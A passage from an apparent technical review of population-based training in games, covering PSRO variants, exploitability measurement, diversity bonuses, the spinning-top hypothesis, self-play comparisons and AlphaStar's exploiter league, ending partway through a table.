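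An iterative procedure can find the least exploitable mixture of stored policies without listing the opponent's strategies. It starts from equal weights, computes a best response to the current mixture, moves weight towards the stored policies that do well against that response, and repeats. If this brings each mixture to within ε of the least exploitable one, exploitability can rise by at most 2ε per round. But choosing one mixture takes many best responses, and in a large game each one requires a training run. The practical version therefore keeps a single opponent in training and adjusts the mixture a little at a time as that opponent improves. McAleer and colleagues acknowledge that this version loses the guarantees, although exploitability rarely rose in their tests.

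The method can also get stuck. Against a mix of one third rock and two thirds paper, paper and scissors are equally good responses. If the oracle returns paper, which is already in the set, nothing changes and exploitability stays at 1/3. The proof avoids this by requiring the oracle to return a best response outside the set whenever one exists. A learning algorithm does not inherently favor such a response, so McAleer and colleagues suggest rewarding it for finding strategies that differ from those in the set, as a separate family of PSRO variants does.

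*Self-Play PSRO* (2022) goes further by changing the kind of policy added to the population. Alongside the usual best response, it trains a second policy against the opponent currently exploiting the mixture, and adds that policy's average over the round. This average can be random, so adding one policy can achieve as much as adding several. In rock-paper-scissors, one policy that throws each shape a third of the time would solve the game.

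Zhang and colleagues object that Anytime PSRO still adds a response to one mixture without checking whether the addition improves the strategy set. Their method, Global PSRO, tries several additions and compares them.

1. Explore. Take one mixture from an ordinary solver and draw others at random, for a total of 16 in their Leduc hold'em experiments. Train a response to each one.
2. Select. For each response, estimate what the population exploitability would be if that response joined. Keep the response that gives the lowest figure, and also add the opponent that best exploited the enlarged set during this test.

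Random mixtures are useful because small changes in a mixture usually leave its best response the same. The space of mixtures therefore divides into regions, each with its own best response, and the probability that a random draw finds a given response equals the size of its region. If the stored strategies are rock and paper, the best response is scissors when the share of rock is below one third and paper when it is above. The chance that fifteen random draws all miss scissors is about 0.2%.

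To limit the amount of training, Global PSRO uses a single network to produce all the candidate responses, with the mixture as an input. It trains a second network of the same kind for the tests. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the method usually reached lower population exploitability than other versions of PSRO for the same amount of play.

If best responses are exact, Global PSRO keeps the finite convergence of the solver it builds on, provided that it always includes that solver's mixture and prefers its response in a tie. For games built to defeat a given solver, Zhang and colleagues also prove that the expected number of additions is at most

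2 + 2S / (1 − (1 − c)^(K−1))

or N − 1 if that is smaller. K is the number of mixtures per round, and c is a lower bound on the chance that a random mixture leads to a given missing equilibrium strategy. If S = 1, K = 16 and c = 0.1, the bound is 4.5 additions. If c = 0.001 it is 136, which in a game with 100 strategies is worse than simply adding them all. The value of c depends on the game, and no one knows it in advance for a large one. A counter-strategy that is a best response only to a very narrow range of mixtures would remain hard to find.

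### What fails in large games

The convergence proof requires exact best responses, a correct payoff table and as many rounds as convergence takes. Large games fail all three conditions, and each failure has different consequences.

*Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) notes that if every response is within ε of the best response, the final result is within ε of an equilibrium. Deep reinforcement learning provides no such bound, so the paper calls its result only an "empirical equilibrium". The one exception it identifies is a trained defence that allows no captures. The number of captures cannot fall below zero, so this defence must be a best response if the payoff estimates are accurate. However, the attackers in this game choose from a finite library of policies, so this guarantee does not cover attacks outside the library.

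According to Bighashdel and colleagues, PSRO with the restricted equilibrium converges in finite games even without exact best responses, if training has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists. As in fictitious play, though, the learner may have no realistic chance of finding certain strategies. PSRO then stops as if it had succeeded, because the same learner both proposes new strategies and checks whether any are left to find. The solver cannot correct this, because it can only assign weights to policies already in the population.

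Errors in the payoff table are easier to control. McAleer and colleagues played 3,000 games for each pair of policies in Leduc hold'em. If a game can only end in a win or a loss, worth 1 or −1, the standard error is then about 0.02. When every entry is within δ of the truth, no stored policy can gain more than 2δ against the computed equilibrium, so playing more games lowers this bound. But the number of games needed grows with the table. Two sets of 100 policies make 10,000 pairs, or 30 million games at that rate, and with n players and K policies each, the table has K^n entries. Lanctot and colleagues describe a version without a table, which trains a fixed number of policies in parallel, each against the ones below it, and updates the weights as game results come in. The processes use slightly outdated copies of one another's policies, so this version only approximates PSRO.

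The number of rounds is a harder limit, because every round requires at least one full training run. In the 13-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game, Zhang and colleagues trained each response for 2.4 million steps and stopped at 153.6 million in total, which allows at most 64 responses. No useful guarantee holds after so few rounds. The exact form of Anytime PSRO ensures only that the last mixture is no worse than the earlier ones.

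Newer theory gives rates of convergence, but only for exploitability by strategies that have already been discovered. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) studies a version that adjusts its weights continuously instead of solving each restricted game. A new strategy receives the weight it would have earned had it been there from the start, which is easy to compute from its payoff against the opponent's average play. After T rounds with k strategies stored, exploitability by those strategies shrinks in proportion to √(k/T), provided that payoffs are exact and new strategies do not receive too much of the weight at once. Full exploitability adds the extra gain available from strategies outside the stored set, and the theorem puts no limit on that gain.

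Lowering one term can raise the other. With rock and paper stored, pure paper has a first term of 0 and a second term of 1, because neither stored shape beats it but scissors does. For a mixture of one third rock and two thirds paper, the first term is 1/3, because paper gains that much, and the second is 0, because scissors gains no more than paper. Pure paper therefore does better than the mixture against the stored policies alone, even though the mixture is safer.

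## How many strategies a population needs

In a large game, PSRO can feasibly train perhaps a few dozen policies. A population needs only the highest-rated policy in a purely transitive game, but it needs all three shapes in rock-paper-scissors. For games in between, the number depends on how much of the play is cyclic.

### Splitting a game into ratings and cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues separate the two parts with a simple calculation. Let φ(i, j) be the average payoff of agent i against agent j. An agent's rating is its average payoff against everyone in the pool, including a draw with itself:

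f(i) = average over all j of φ(i, j)

The transitive part of each result is the difference in ratings, f(i) − f(j), and the cyclic part is the remainder. Here is an example with three agents.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| B | −4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 1 | −4 | 0 | −1 |

The ratings predict that A beats B by 1 point, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 2. Subtracting these predictions from the real results leaves A beating B by 3, B beating C by 3, and C beating A by 3. This remainder is the cyclic part, and it is equivalent to rock-paper-scissors with 3 points for a win. Each agent's results in the cyclic part average to zero, so its gains against some opponents are equal to its losses against others.

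The split depends on who is in the pool. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors every shape has a rating of 0, but adding a second copy of scissors raises rock's rating to 0.25 and lowers paper's to −0.25, although the game is the same. A game can also have a cyclic part without containing a cycle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes games in which one player beats everyone and still gets a lower rating than a rival. Suppose player 1 beats players 2 and 3 in 55% of games, while player 2 beats player 3 in 95%. There is no cycle, but player 2 has a higher average win rate than player 1 and therefore a higher rating.

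### Gamescapes and rectified PSRO

Balduzzi and colleagues represent each agent by the list of its results against the population. The empirical gamescape is the set of all lists that mixtures of the agents can produce. Two agents with different results form a line segment, and rock, paper and scissors form a triangle. Adding a second copy of scissors doesn't change the triangle.

Their goal is to enlarge the gamescape, which goes beyond finding an equilibrium. In a game where either player can force a draw, the equilibrium is trivial, but there are still strategies to discover that beat opponents who decline the draw. Ordinary PSRO's objective is already met once its population contains an equilibrium.

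Rectified PSRO is their method for continuing. It computes the equilibrium of the payoff table, takes every agent that has positive weight in it, and trains a new version of each one against only the agents that it already beats or ties. Opponents with more weight in the equilibrium appear more often. The quantity that this training increases is called effective diversity:

d = sum over i and j of p(i) · p(j) · max(φ(i, j), 0)

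Here p(i) is the equilibrium weight of agent i. The value is 1/3 for rock-paper-scissors and zero if one agent beats all the others.

Training agents to fix their weaknesses can shrink the gamescape. If rock trains against paper, it becomes more like scissors, and if all three shapes train this way, they move toward one another. If training instead ignores weaknesses, a rock player that only sometimes beats scissors learns to beat it more reliably, which makes the gamescape larger. But then no agent learns to defend itself, so any defence has to come from mixing agents.

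Balduzzi and colleagues tested the method on two games about dividing limited resources. One was Colonel Blotto, in which each player spreads 10 coins over three areas and wins an area by placing more coins there. The rectified populations beat those of ordinary PSRO, fictitious play and self-play across a wide range of training budgets. However, the researchers only compared populations with each other and did not measure exploitability. They also acknowledge that the method can fail by collecting many exploits that each work against only one opponent.

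However, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* that rectified PSRO can stop improving before it reaches an equilibrium. In their test on an eight-card version of Goofspiel, ordinary PSRO won 61% of its games against rectified PSRO.

### Differences that do not help

Researchers have since proposed other ways to make a population diverse. They usually add a diversity bonus to the payoff that a new policy trains on, according to Bighashdel and colleagues. Their measures of diversity differ, and each can reward useless variation.

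| Measure | What earns the bonus | What can earn it without lowering exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Effective diversity | Large wins between agents that the equilibrium uses | An exploit that works against one opponent only |
| Expected cardinality | Results unlike those of the other agents | A second copy of scissors |
| Response diversity | Results outside the gamescape | Losing on purpose |
| Behavioural diversity | Situations and actions that are rare in current play | A pointless detour |
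| Policy space diversity | Action probabilities that no mixture of stored policies matches | Losing on purpose, or a pointless detour |

*Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) introduced expected cardinality, the average size of a random group of agents drawn so that agents with similar results rarely appear together. In Yao and colleagues' version, it equals 1.5 for rock-paper-scissors, and adding a second copy of scissors raises it to about 1.67.

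Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) introduced response diversity and behavioural diversity in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*. They measure behavioural diversity by comparing how often the new policy and the current mixture reach each situation and take each action there. Computing this exactly is impractical in a large game, so they train a network on situations from current play and give the new policy a bonus wherever that network predicts badly. They add response diversity because a small difference in behaviour can make a large difference to the outcome. In a maze, for example, one different turn can decide whether the agent gets out.

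Response diversity is the squared distance between a new policy's list of results and the gamescape. Suppose both players have stored rock and paper. Rock's results against those two are (0, −1) and paper's are (1, 0). Scissors would add (−1, 1), at a squared distance of 4.5 from the gamescape. If the rules also let a player resign and lose a point, resigning would add (−1, −1), at a squared distance of 1, and would receive a bonus even though no sensible mixture would use it.

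The measure can also miss a useful policy. Suppose a player has stored paper and scissors and the opponent has stored only rock. Paper wins a point and scissors loses one, so mixtures of the two can produce any average from −1 to 1. Adding rock, which draws, would therefore add no bonus, yet it would lower the player's population exploitability from 1/3 to zero. Yao and colleagues prove more generally that a larger gamescape is neither sufficient nor necessary for lower population exploitability. Exploitability depends on all opponents, including those missing from the stored set that the gamescape covers.

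Their alternative, policy space diversity, compares the policies themselves. It rewards a new policy for its distance from the policy hull, which is the set of all mixtures of stored policies. The distance is the average difference in action probabilities over the situations that arise in play. Enlarging the hull never raises population exploitability, but it may not lower it. No mixture of rock and paper ever resigns, so resigning would also earn this bonus, and the payoff term has to keep the search from choosing it. Yao and colleagues prove that their method can stop only at an equilibrium if every round finds a policy that exactly maximizes payoff and bonus together.

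In practice the bonus sometimes helps. Yao and colleagues' method won an average of 62% of its Goofspiel games against three other versions of PSRO, but the best bonus size varied between games and they offer no rule for choosing it. Zhang and colleagues later found that Global PSRO, which selects new strategies by their estimated effect on population exploitability, did better than this method with the same amount of training. Adding a diversity bonus to Global PSRO's search helped most in Leduc hold'em and had small or inconsistent effects elsewhere. In *A-PSRO*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) likewise argue that more diversity does not guarantee convergence or lower exploitability. They train each new strategy directly on how well it does against its own best response.

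### The spinning-top hypothesis

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, so training would be infeasible if a population had to contain every strategy that belongs to some cycle. In the paper's construction, each player encodes its own identity number in its early moves, reads the opponent's number, and looks up in a shared list which of them should win. The designated loser then plays to lose. Because the list can contain any pattern of wins and losses, it can arrange the strategies in one enormous cycle.

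These strategies are very weak, and people would almost never play them. Czarnecki and colleagues propose that in games people enjoy, cycles occur mostly among players of middling strength. They picture such a game as a spinning top, with height representing strength and width representing the amount of cycling. There are few ways to play extremely well or to lose to everyone, but many mediocre styles that beat some rivals and lose to others. If this is right, training needs a large population at first and a smaller one as the agents improve.

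To measure the shape, they sort strategies into Nash clusters. The first cluster contains every strategy with positive weight in the equilibrium of the payoff table. They remove those strategies, compute the equilibrium of the rest to get the second cluster, and repeat until none are left. For example, if rock-paper-scissors also had a champion that beats the other three moves and a dud that loses to everything, the first cluster would be the champion, the second would be rock, paper and scissors, and the third would be the dud.

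They prove that if a population contains a whole Nash cluster, any new policy that beats every member must come from a higher cluster. This is because such a policy would also beat the cluster's equilibrium mixture, which loses to nothing in its own cluster or below. In the example, paper beats a population with only rock and is in the same cluster, but only the champion beats a population with all three shapes.

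The theorem holds whether or not the game is shaped like a spinning top. The shape matters only for the further claim that the clusters, and so the populations needed, get smaller near the top. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that finding the cluster sizes requires traversing the whole game tree, which would solve the game. The theorem also assumes that the learner can find a policy that beats every member of the population. *NeuPL* (2022), which stores a whole population in a single network, notes that the number of distinct policies in such a population depends on the network's capacity and the quality of its learned responses as well as on the game.

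### The evidence for the shape

Czarnecki and colleagues looked for the shape in nine games and found it in all of them. Eight were small board games, such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each of these they collected about 1,000 agents, which were search programs with different search depths and random seeds, including some that tried to lose. The ninth game was StarCraft II, for which they used 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar. They caution that the StarCraft sample describes AlphaStar's training more than the game, since the early agents look weak partly because later ones trained to beat them.

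They also simulated training inside these samples. At each step, they replaced the oldest member of the population with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, which varied by game, training reached the strongest agents in almost every case. Not every game has this shape, however. In Colonel Blotto, the clusters keep growing toward the top because a player has to mix over more and more allocations to stay unpredictable. Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards, seems to behave the same way. The hypothesis is therefore a poor guide to games in which hidden information or simultaneous moves make randomness essential.

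Games between people give some independent support. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, objected that artificial agents may play quite unlike people, and they analysed more than a billion human chess games from two online servers. Cycles were most common among players rated about 1300 to 1700 and became rarer at higher ratings. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern for Chinese chess. But these were ordinary games, and they contain little information about what happens when someone searches for a flaw in one particular opponent.

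### Weak players that beat champions

The samples also leave out opponents trained to beat a particular strong agent. Tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10^567 strategies, and none of the 1,000 sampled search programs was trained that way. Small games are also unusual because agents can play them perfectly. In tic-tac-toe, a search nine moves deep reaches the end of the game, so nothing can beat the strongest sampled agents. No program is known to play perfectly in full-size Go, however strong it is on average.

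Wang and colleagues raise their Go result as a direct objection to the hypothesis, since their adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. In a pool of only KataGo and an amateur, KataGo forms the top cluster alone. If the adversary joins, the three players form a cycle and the equilibrium gives each about a third of the weight, so all three, including the amateur, are in the top cluster. The theorem on population size still holds, but a population of strong all-round players no longer contains the cluster it would need.

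A defender of the hypothesis can answer that KataGo was never near the top. An adversary may play badly against amateurs because it trained only against KataGo. A strong human who has learned the attack can beat both KataGo and the amateur, so that player ranks above KataGo and there is no cycle. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis much less useful for training. A developer can measure an agent's average strength, but if that does not show how close the agent is to the top, the developer cannot use it to tell when a small population is enough.

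Another reply is that such adversaries may be rare. If this means that they make up a tiny share of all strategies, it is true but unimportant, because strong strategies are just as rare and training finds them anyway. If it means that they seldom appear in ordinary play, it explains why average results look good but offers no protection against an opponent who is looking for one. Rarity matters here only if it means that they are hard to find by searching. But Czarnecki and colleagues themselves warn that a learning algorithm asked to beat certain opponents may find a very weak strategy that happens to do so, and they mention exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2.

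We would have evidence that adversaries are hard to find if different attack methods kept arriving at the same few strategies, and each new attack took much more effort once the agent had trained against the earlier ones. We would have evidence against this if repaired agents kept losing to new kinds of weak opponent that took similar effort to find, or if people found such strategies without a computer's help. One failed attack is little evidence either way, because a different adversary may still beat the same program.

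In small games, researchers could test this more directly by computing exact best responses to strong but imperfect agents and measuring how those responses do against ordinary players. A best response can play badly in situations its target never brings about, so the test should use whichever best response is strongest against other players. If even that one often loses to mediocre players, then many strategies just below perfect play still beat one another in cycles, and strong agents still need large populations.

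## Measured exploitability in games small enough to solve

In a card game with three or six cards, a computer can find the exact best response to a trained agent within seconds. Researchers have used such games to compare neural fictitious self-play and versions of PSRO with one another, and more recently with simple self-play.

### Computing an exact best response

Kuhn poker has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and takes a card. The first player may check or bet one more chip, and the second may bet after a check. A player facing a bet must call or fold, and the higher card wins if nobody folds. At equilibrium, the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average.

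Suppose the first player always bets with a king, bluffs with a jack 60% of the time, and checks with a queen. After checking, this player folds a jack to a bet but calls with a queen two thirds of the time. To find the second player's best response, the computer works backwards from the end of the game. In each situation, it weights each card the first player might hold by how likely that player was to get there with it.

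For example, the second player might hold the queen and face a bet. The opponent is equally likely to have been dealt the jack or the king, but bets 60% of the time with the jack and always with the king, so the jack has weight 0.6 and the king has weight 1. Folding loses one chip in either case, for a weighted total of −1.6. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, for a weighted total of 1.2 − 2 = −0.8, so the best response is to call. The second player must choose the same action against both cards because they can't see which one the opponent holds.

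Doing this for every card and every sequence of bets gives the second player an average of 0.144 chips per hand. Equilibrium play would give 1/18, or 0.056, so the first player's exploitability is 0.089 chips per hand. It would be zero if the first player bluffed with only a third of the jacks.

The same procedure works in larger games. The most important measure of size is the number of information states, the situations a player can tell apart. Leduc hold'em has 936, and Liar's Dice, a bidding game about hidden dice, has 24,576 when each player rolls one six-sided die. Rudolph and colleagues extended exact measurement to five games with 6 to 27 million information states. One is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice each, and the others are versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex, a game about connecting opposite edges of the board, in which players cannot see each other's moves. Because the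 full trees of these games have up to 29 billion states, their program instead uses a list of each player's possible sequences of observations and actions, which is about 1,000 times more compact, and generates payoffs as needed. Computing a best response takes less than a minute on one 24-core processor.

### Early results and overfitting to a partner

Leduc hold'em became the standard test. Heinrich and Silver used it for neural fictitious self-play in 2016, and Lanctot and colleagues used it for PSRO a year later. PSRO reduced exploitability faster at first, possibly because its mixtures of opponents were better than an equally weighted one, but then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play reached a lower final exploitability.

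Lanctot and colleagues also devised a test, joint policy correlation, for whether agents have adapted too closely to their training partners. It doesn't require computing a best response, so it works in games that are too large to solve. They ran the same training five times, with two agents learning together in each run, then paired the first agent from one run with the second agent from another. On one map of a simple laser tag game, agents scored an average of 30.44 with their own training partners and 20.03 with agents from other runs, a loss of 34.2%. On two other maps, the losses were 62.5% and 71.7%. A parallel version of PSRO reduced the three losses to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0%.

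The unfamiliar opponents in this test were not trained to exploit the policies they faced, so a large loss reveals a narrow policy, but a small loss does not show that a policy is hard to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, if no training run ever discovers scissors, the agents will lose little to one another but will all be vulnerable to scissors.

### Global PSRO against earlier versions

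Global PSRO trains several candidate policies per round and keeps the one that seems to improve the population most. Zhang and colleagues compared methods using the same total number of game steps for each, including the steps Global PSRO uses to evaluate candidates. They trained the responses with PPO, a policy-gradient method, and averaged the results of four runs.

Global PSRO had lower population exploitability than earlier versions of PSRO in Leduc hold'em and a small version of Liar's Dice, where this measure can be computed exactly. In Kuhn poker, ordinary PSRO did slightly better. Kuhn poker is so small that a few policies represent most of the game, which leaves little to gain from choosing them carefully.

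The population exploitability figures for Goofspiel are estimates made with learned attackers, because the exact calculation required too much computation. The table gives the results for the 13-card version. If a method can use different meta-strategy solvers, its figures are for the equilibrium of the payoff table unless the row lists another solver.

| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million | 153.6 million |
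|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| Ordinary PSRO | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| PSRO with equal weights | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| PSRO with projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.498 | 0.366 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| PSRO with a policy space diversity bonus | 0.670 | 0.335 | 0.211 |
| NeuPL (whole population in one network) | 0.337 | 0.225 | 0.142 |

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, then 0.046 means the attacker wins about 52% of games against the best mixture, ignoring draws, and 0.193 means about 60%. Global PSRO reached 0.160 after 38.4 million steps, so it beat ordinary PSRO's final result with a quarter of the budget.

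These estimates are noisy. Adding policies cannot raise population exploitability, yet the estimate for Global PSRO rose from 0.056 at 76.8 million steps to 0.084 at 96 million. Global PSRO also uses the same kind of estimate to choose its policies, so neither training nor the final score will reflect a weakness that these attackers cannot find. The smaller games provide some reassurance, because results improved only modestly when Zhang and colleagues let the method choose policies using exact values.

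### Cutting the cost

Ordinary PSRO trains each player's response in separate games. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) proposes recording one set of games between the stored mixtures and computing every player's response from it. With two players, this halves the number of training games, from 2 million to 1 million over 100 rounds in the paper's poker experiments.

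The method's exact NashConv stayed close to PSRO's in Kuhn poker but stopped improving in Leduc hold'em. The stored policies seldom visit the situations that a good new response would lead to, so the recordings contain too little information about them. The most effective remedy was to have each player follow the response still in training half the time, which brought NashConv close to PSRO's with half the training games. Returning to separate training every tenth round closed the remaining gap and brought the total to 1.1 million games.

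The accompanying theorem guarantees a result within ε + 2Rδ of an equilibrium, where ε is the error in the responses, R is the range of payoffs and δ is the share of exploratory play. When δ is 0.5, the second term equals R, so any strategy satisfies the bound. The case for the method at this setting therefore rests on experiments with three runs per method. The poker experiments also used responses computed from a learned model of the game, without the neural networks that larger games require.

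PSRO needs extra games to fill in its payoff table. If two players have 99 policies each and both add one, there are 199 new pairings. At 1,000 games per pairing, that is 199,000 games, while training a response usually takes around 10,000, according to *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method avoids these extra games by building a rough payoff table from training results. It also limits the number of stored policies, and a limit of 30 worked well in Leduc hold'em and Goofspiel. When the set is full, the method discards a policy from the lowest Nash cluster, so a policy with a poor average result can stay if it beats one of the best policies.

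Ordinary PSRO took 2.58 times as long as this method in Leduc hold'em, 1.81 times as long in two-player Goofspiel and 6.23 times as long in three-player Goofspiel. The faster method also ended with lower exploitability in both two-player games. For the three-player game, the researchers compared skill ratings from games between the methods, which give much less information about possible counter-strategies. However, the method has no accurate payoff table for choosing the final mixture. Discarding policies is also risky because the agent no longer trains against them, and performance fell significantly when the researchers discarded policies at random.

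### Responses written as programs

In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) ask a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write each response as a program, instead of using reinforcement learning to find a policy by trial and error. The prompt contains the rules of the game and either the current opponents' code or a description of how they play. In one variant, the model revises a losing program up to ten times. Another uses AlphaEvolve, which has a language model modify many programs in parallel and favours those that score well.

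The method was tested in matches of 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors, in which a player can look for patterns in the opponent's choices. The opponents were 43 hand-written programs from international competitions. The table gives each method's average margin (throws won minus throws lost) against all 43 programs, and its loss to the program that beat it most heavily.

| Method | Average margin | Worst loss |
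|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Repeated revision, with opponents' code | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| One attempt, with no information about opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| Q-learning with a ten-round memory | −0.5 | 8.6 |
| Contextual regret minimization | 164.8 | 16.3 |

Hennes and colleagues call the last column "within population exploitability". It considers only a fixed set of 43 opponents, whereas population exploitability as defined earlier allows any legal opponent. The scale runs from 0, if no program wins on average, to 1,000, if one of them wins every throw. AlphaEvolve's result of 25.2 is therefore a loss of about 2.5% of the maximum, and it varied by ±20.3 over five runs. For comparison, a player who throws at random will typically finish a single match about 26 throws ahead or behind by luck.

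Writing responses as programs worked much better than training neural networks in this test, but two older learning methods had smaller worst losses. Without information about the opponents, the language model wrote programs that beat most of the 43 but lost very badly to at least one.

This test is somewhat relevant to human-reachable strategies, because people wrote all 43 programs. But they weren't trying to beat this agent, and someone who studied its code might do far better. If a program uses no randomness, for example, an opponent with a copy can predict every throw. Hennes and colleagues also acknowledge that the language model probably learned about strategies for the game from its training data.

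In 100-hand matches of Leduc hold'em, the AlphaEvolve variant lost an average of 4.4 chips to a near-perfect equilibrium player, while PSRO with neural networks lost 58.4. Against a player who always calls, the AlphaEvolve variant won 110.3 chips, compared with 62.1 for the equilibrium player, because it learned during the match to stop bluffing. The only other test opponent folds whenever possible, so these results cover a very small part of the strategy space.

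### Self-play without a stored population

The strongest evidence against all of these methods comes from Rudolph and colleagues, who asked whether training needs a population of opponents. They compared seven algorithms, including neural fictitious self-play and the original PSRO. Three of the others were policy-gradient methods that train a single network against itself, with a bonus for random play and a limit on how far each update can move the policy. Two of these, PPO and PPG, are standard single-agent methods, and the third, magnetic mirror descent, was designed for games.

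The study tested 50 combinations of settings for each algorithm in each of the five large games, with three runs per combination. The best five combinations then got ten fresh runs each, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps. The three policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were about equal. Neural fictitious self-play matched them in a few cases, but PSRO was rarely close.

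Exploitability in these games runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the best response wins every game from either side. In the two versions of Hex, at least half of the PSRO settings ended at 1. Across the four tic-tac-toe and Hex games, even the best tenth of PSRO settings still had an exploitability of about 0.72 to 0.80, depending on the game. Magnetic mirror descent reached about 0.14 in one of the tic-tac-toe games and about 0.20 in one of the Hex games. Those two figures come from learned attackers, so the true values may be higher, but the exact measurements in the main experiment gave the same ranking.

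Population methods can miss a strategy that people could use. In one of the Hex games, the first player can always win, and Rudolph and colleagues show the whole winning strategy in one diagram, which a person could memorise. PSRO found an equilibrium of this game in some runs but not in others with the same settings.

Earlier studies may have underestimated policy-gradient methods because they gave too small a bonus for random play. The best results came with a weight of 0.05 to 0.2 on this bonus, while popular software libraries use 0 to 0.01 by default. The population methods are also slow, even when best responses are computed exactly instead of learned. In three of the games, 512 rounds of fictitious play with exact best responses left exploitability about 190 to 800 times higher than discounted counterfactual regret minimization did, which improves the policy separately in every information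 state.

Some theory now supports the policy-gradient results as well. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, prove that self-play with one such method approaches a regularized equilibrium, which is an equilibrium of the game with a term such as the randomness bonus added to the payoffs. The guarantee applies to the best policy that appears during training, which may not be the last one.

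### How far the comparison goes

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have settled the question. Four of their five games are similar, they tested only the original versions of PSRO and neural fictitious self-play, and preliminary runs suggested that every algorithm would keep improving after 10 million steps. A longer budget could help PSRO a great deal. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, its estimated population exploitability fell by two thirds between 19.2 and 153.6 million steps. But when Rudolph and colleagues trained each response for longer within the original budget, the results got worse, probably because there was time for fewer responses.

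The comparison also varies the learning algorithm. Both population methods trained their responses with deep Q-learning, while the self-play methods used policy gradients, so some of the difference may come from the algorithm rather than from storing opponents. Global PSRO trains its responses with PPO, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with PPO in self-play. A fair test would use the same learner and training budget for population training and self-play, and measure exact exploitability for both.

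A later comparison suggests that whether PSRO does better depends on how long training lasts. Kubíček and colleagues tested a regularized policy-gradient method in games with continuous actions, such as poker with bets of any size. In sequential games, it matched or beat PSRO's final strategies with 3.5 to 5.5 times fewer samples, but PSRO could get closer to equilibrium with more training. They attribute this to how the policies are represented. Their network mixes a fixed number of bell curves over the possible actions, while PSRO adds another in every round and can eventually represent a more complicated mixture. PPO with a single bell curve could not approximate the equilibrium in most of these games, so the success of simple self-play depends on using a network that can represent the right mixture.

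In three simulated chasing and pushing games, Bighashdel and colleagues found that PSRO had lower estimated exploitability than two standard methods that do not store a population. Those two methods learn deterministic policies, which an opponent can predict, so the result does not contradict the success of self-play with a bonus for randomness.

An agent can become hard to exploit without collecting many opponents if a randomness bonus leads it to mix its actions well. Mixing matters in all the games measured here because they have hidden information or simultaneous moves. In chess or Go, where both players see everything and move in turn, there is always an optimal deterministic policy, and randomness cannot replace knowing the right reply.

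### From small games to large ones

Results in a very small game may not carry over even to a slightly larger one. Sharing recorded games worked in Kuhn poker but failed in Leduc hold'em, while Global PSRO had an advantage only in games larger than Kuhn poker. Rudolph and colleagues argue that Leduc hold'em is also a poor guide, because an agent keeps meeting the same few situations and needs to learn nearly exact probabilities for them. In 10 million steps, an agent could visit each of Leduc hold'em's 936 information states more than 10,000 times on average. Their largest game has 27 million information states, so the same number of steps cannot reach them all, and the network has to generalize.

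That makes the newer tests more realistic, but the games are still short. A 3×3 board leaves little room for a plan that looks bad for dozens of moves before it succeeds. An exact best response would include such a plan if the game allowed one. Low exploitability on a small board therefore does not show that the same training would find and counter long plans on a large one.

An exact score also does not measure how hard a weakness is for people to use. In the Kuhn poker example, the advice is simply to always call with a queen. In a game with millions of information states, the best response might be a list of actions too long to remember. None of these experiments had human players search for weaknesses.

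In games too large to solve, exploitability can only be estimated. Kubíček and colleagues report some negative estimates in a game about dividing resources. True exploitability cannot be negative, so in those cases their learned attacker did worse than equilibrium play would have. They also trained an agent for full-size no-limit Texas hold'em and tested it with local best response, an attack designed for poker. The attack lost about 1.6 big blinds per hand, though a better one might still win.

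## Exploiter agents and the StarCraft II league

An exploiter agent trains only to beat particular opponents. In a league, those opponents then train against it and can learn to defend themselves. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the most elaborate use of exploiters, in AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II.

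In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies on a map they can only partly see. Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, each chosen from around 10^26 possibilities.

DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise. Their job is to expose that one player's flaws, not to become good against everyone.

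### Three kinds of learner

Every AlphaStar agent starts as a copy of a neural network trained on 971,000 recorded games by human players in the top 22% to imitate how they play. The agents then improve by reinforcement learning, and the league periodically adds a frozen copy of each one to a pool of past opponents.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3, one per race | 3, one per race | 6, two per race |
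| Opponents | Current main agents and the whole pool | Current main agents, or older copies of them | The whole pool |
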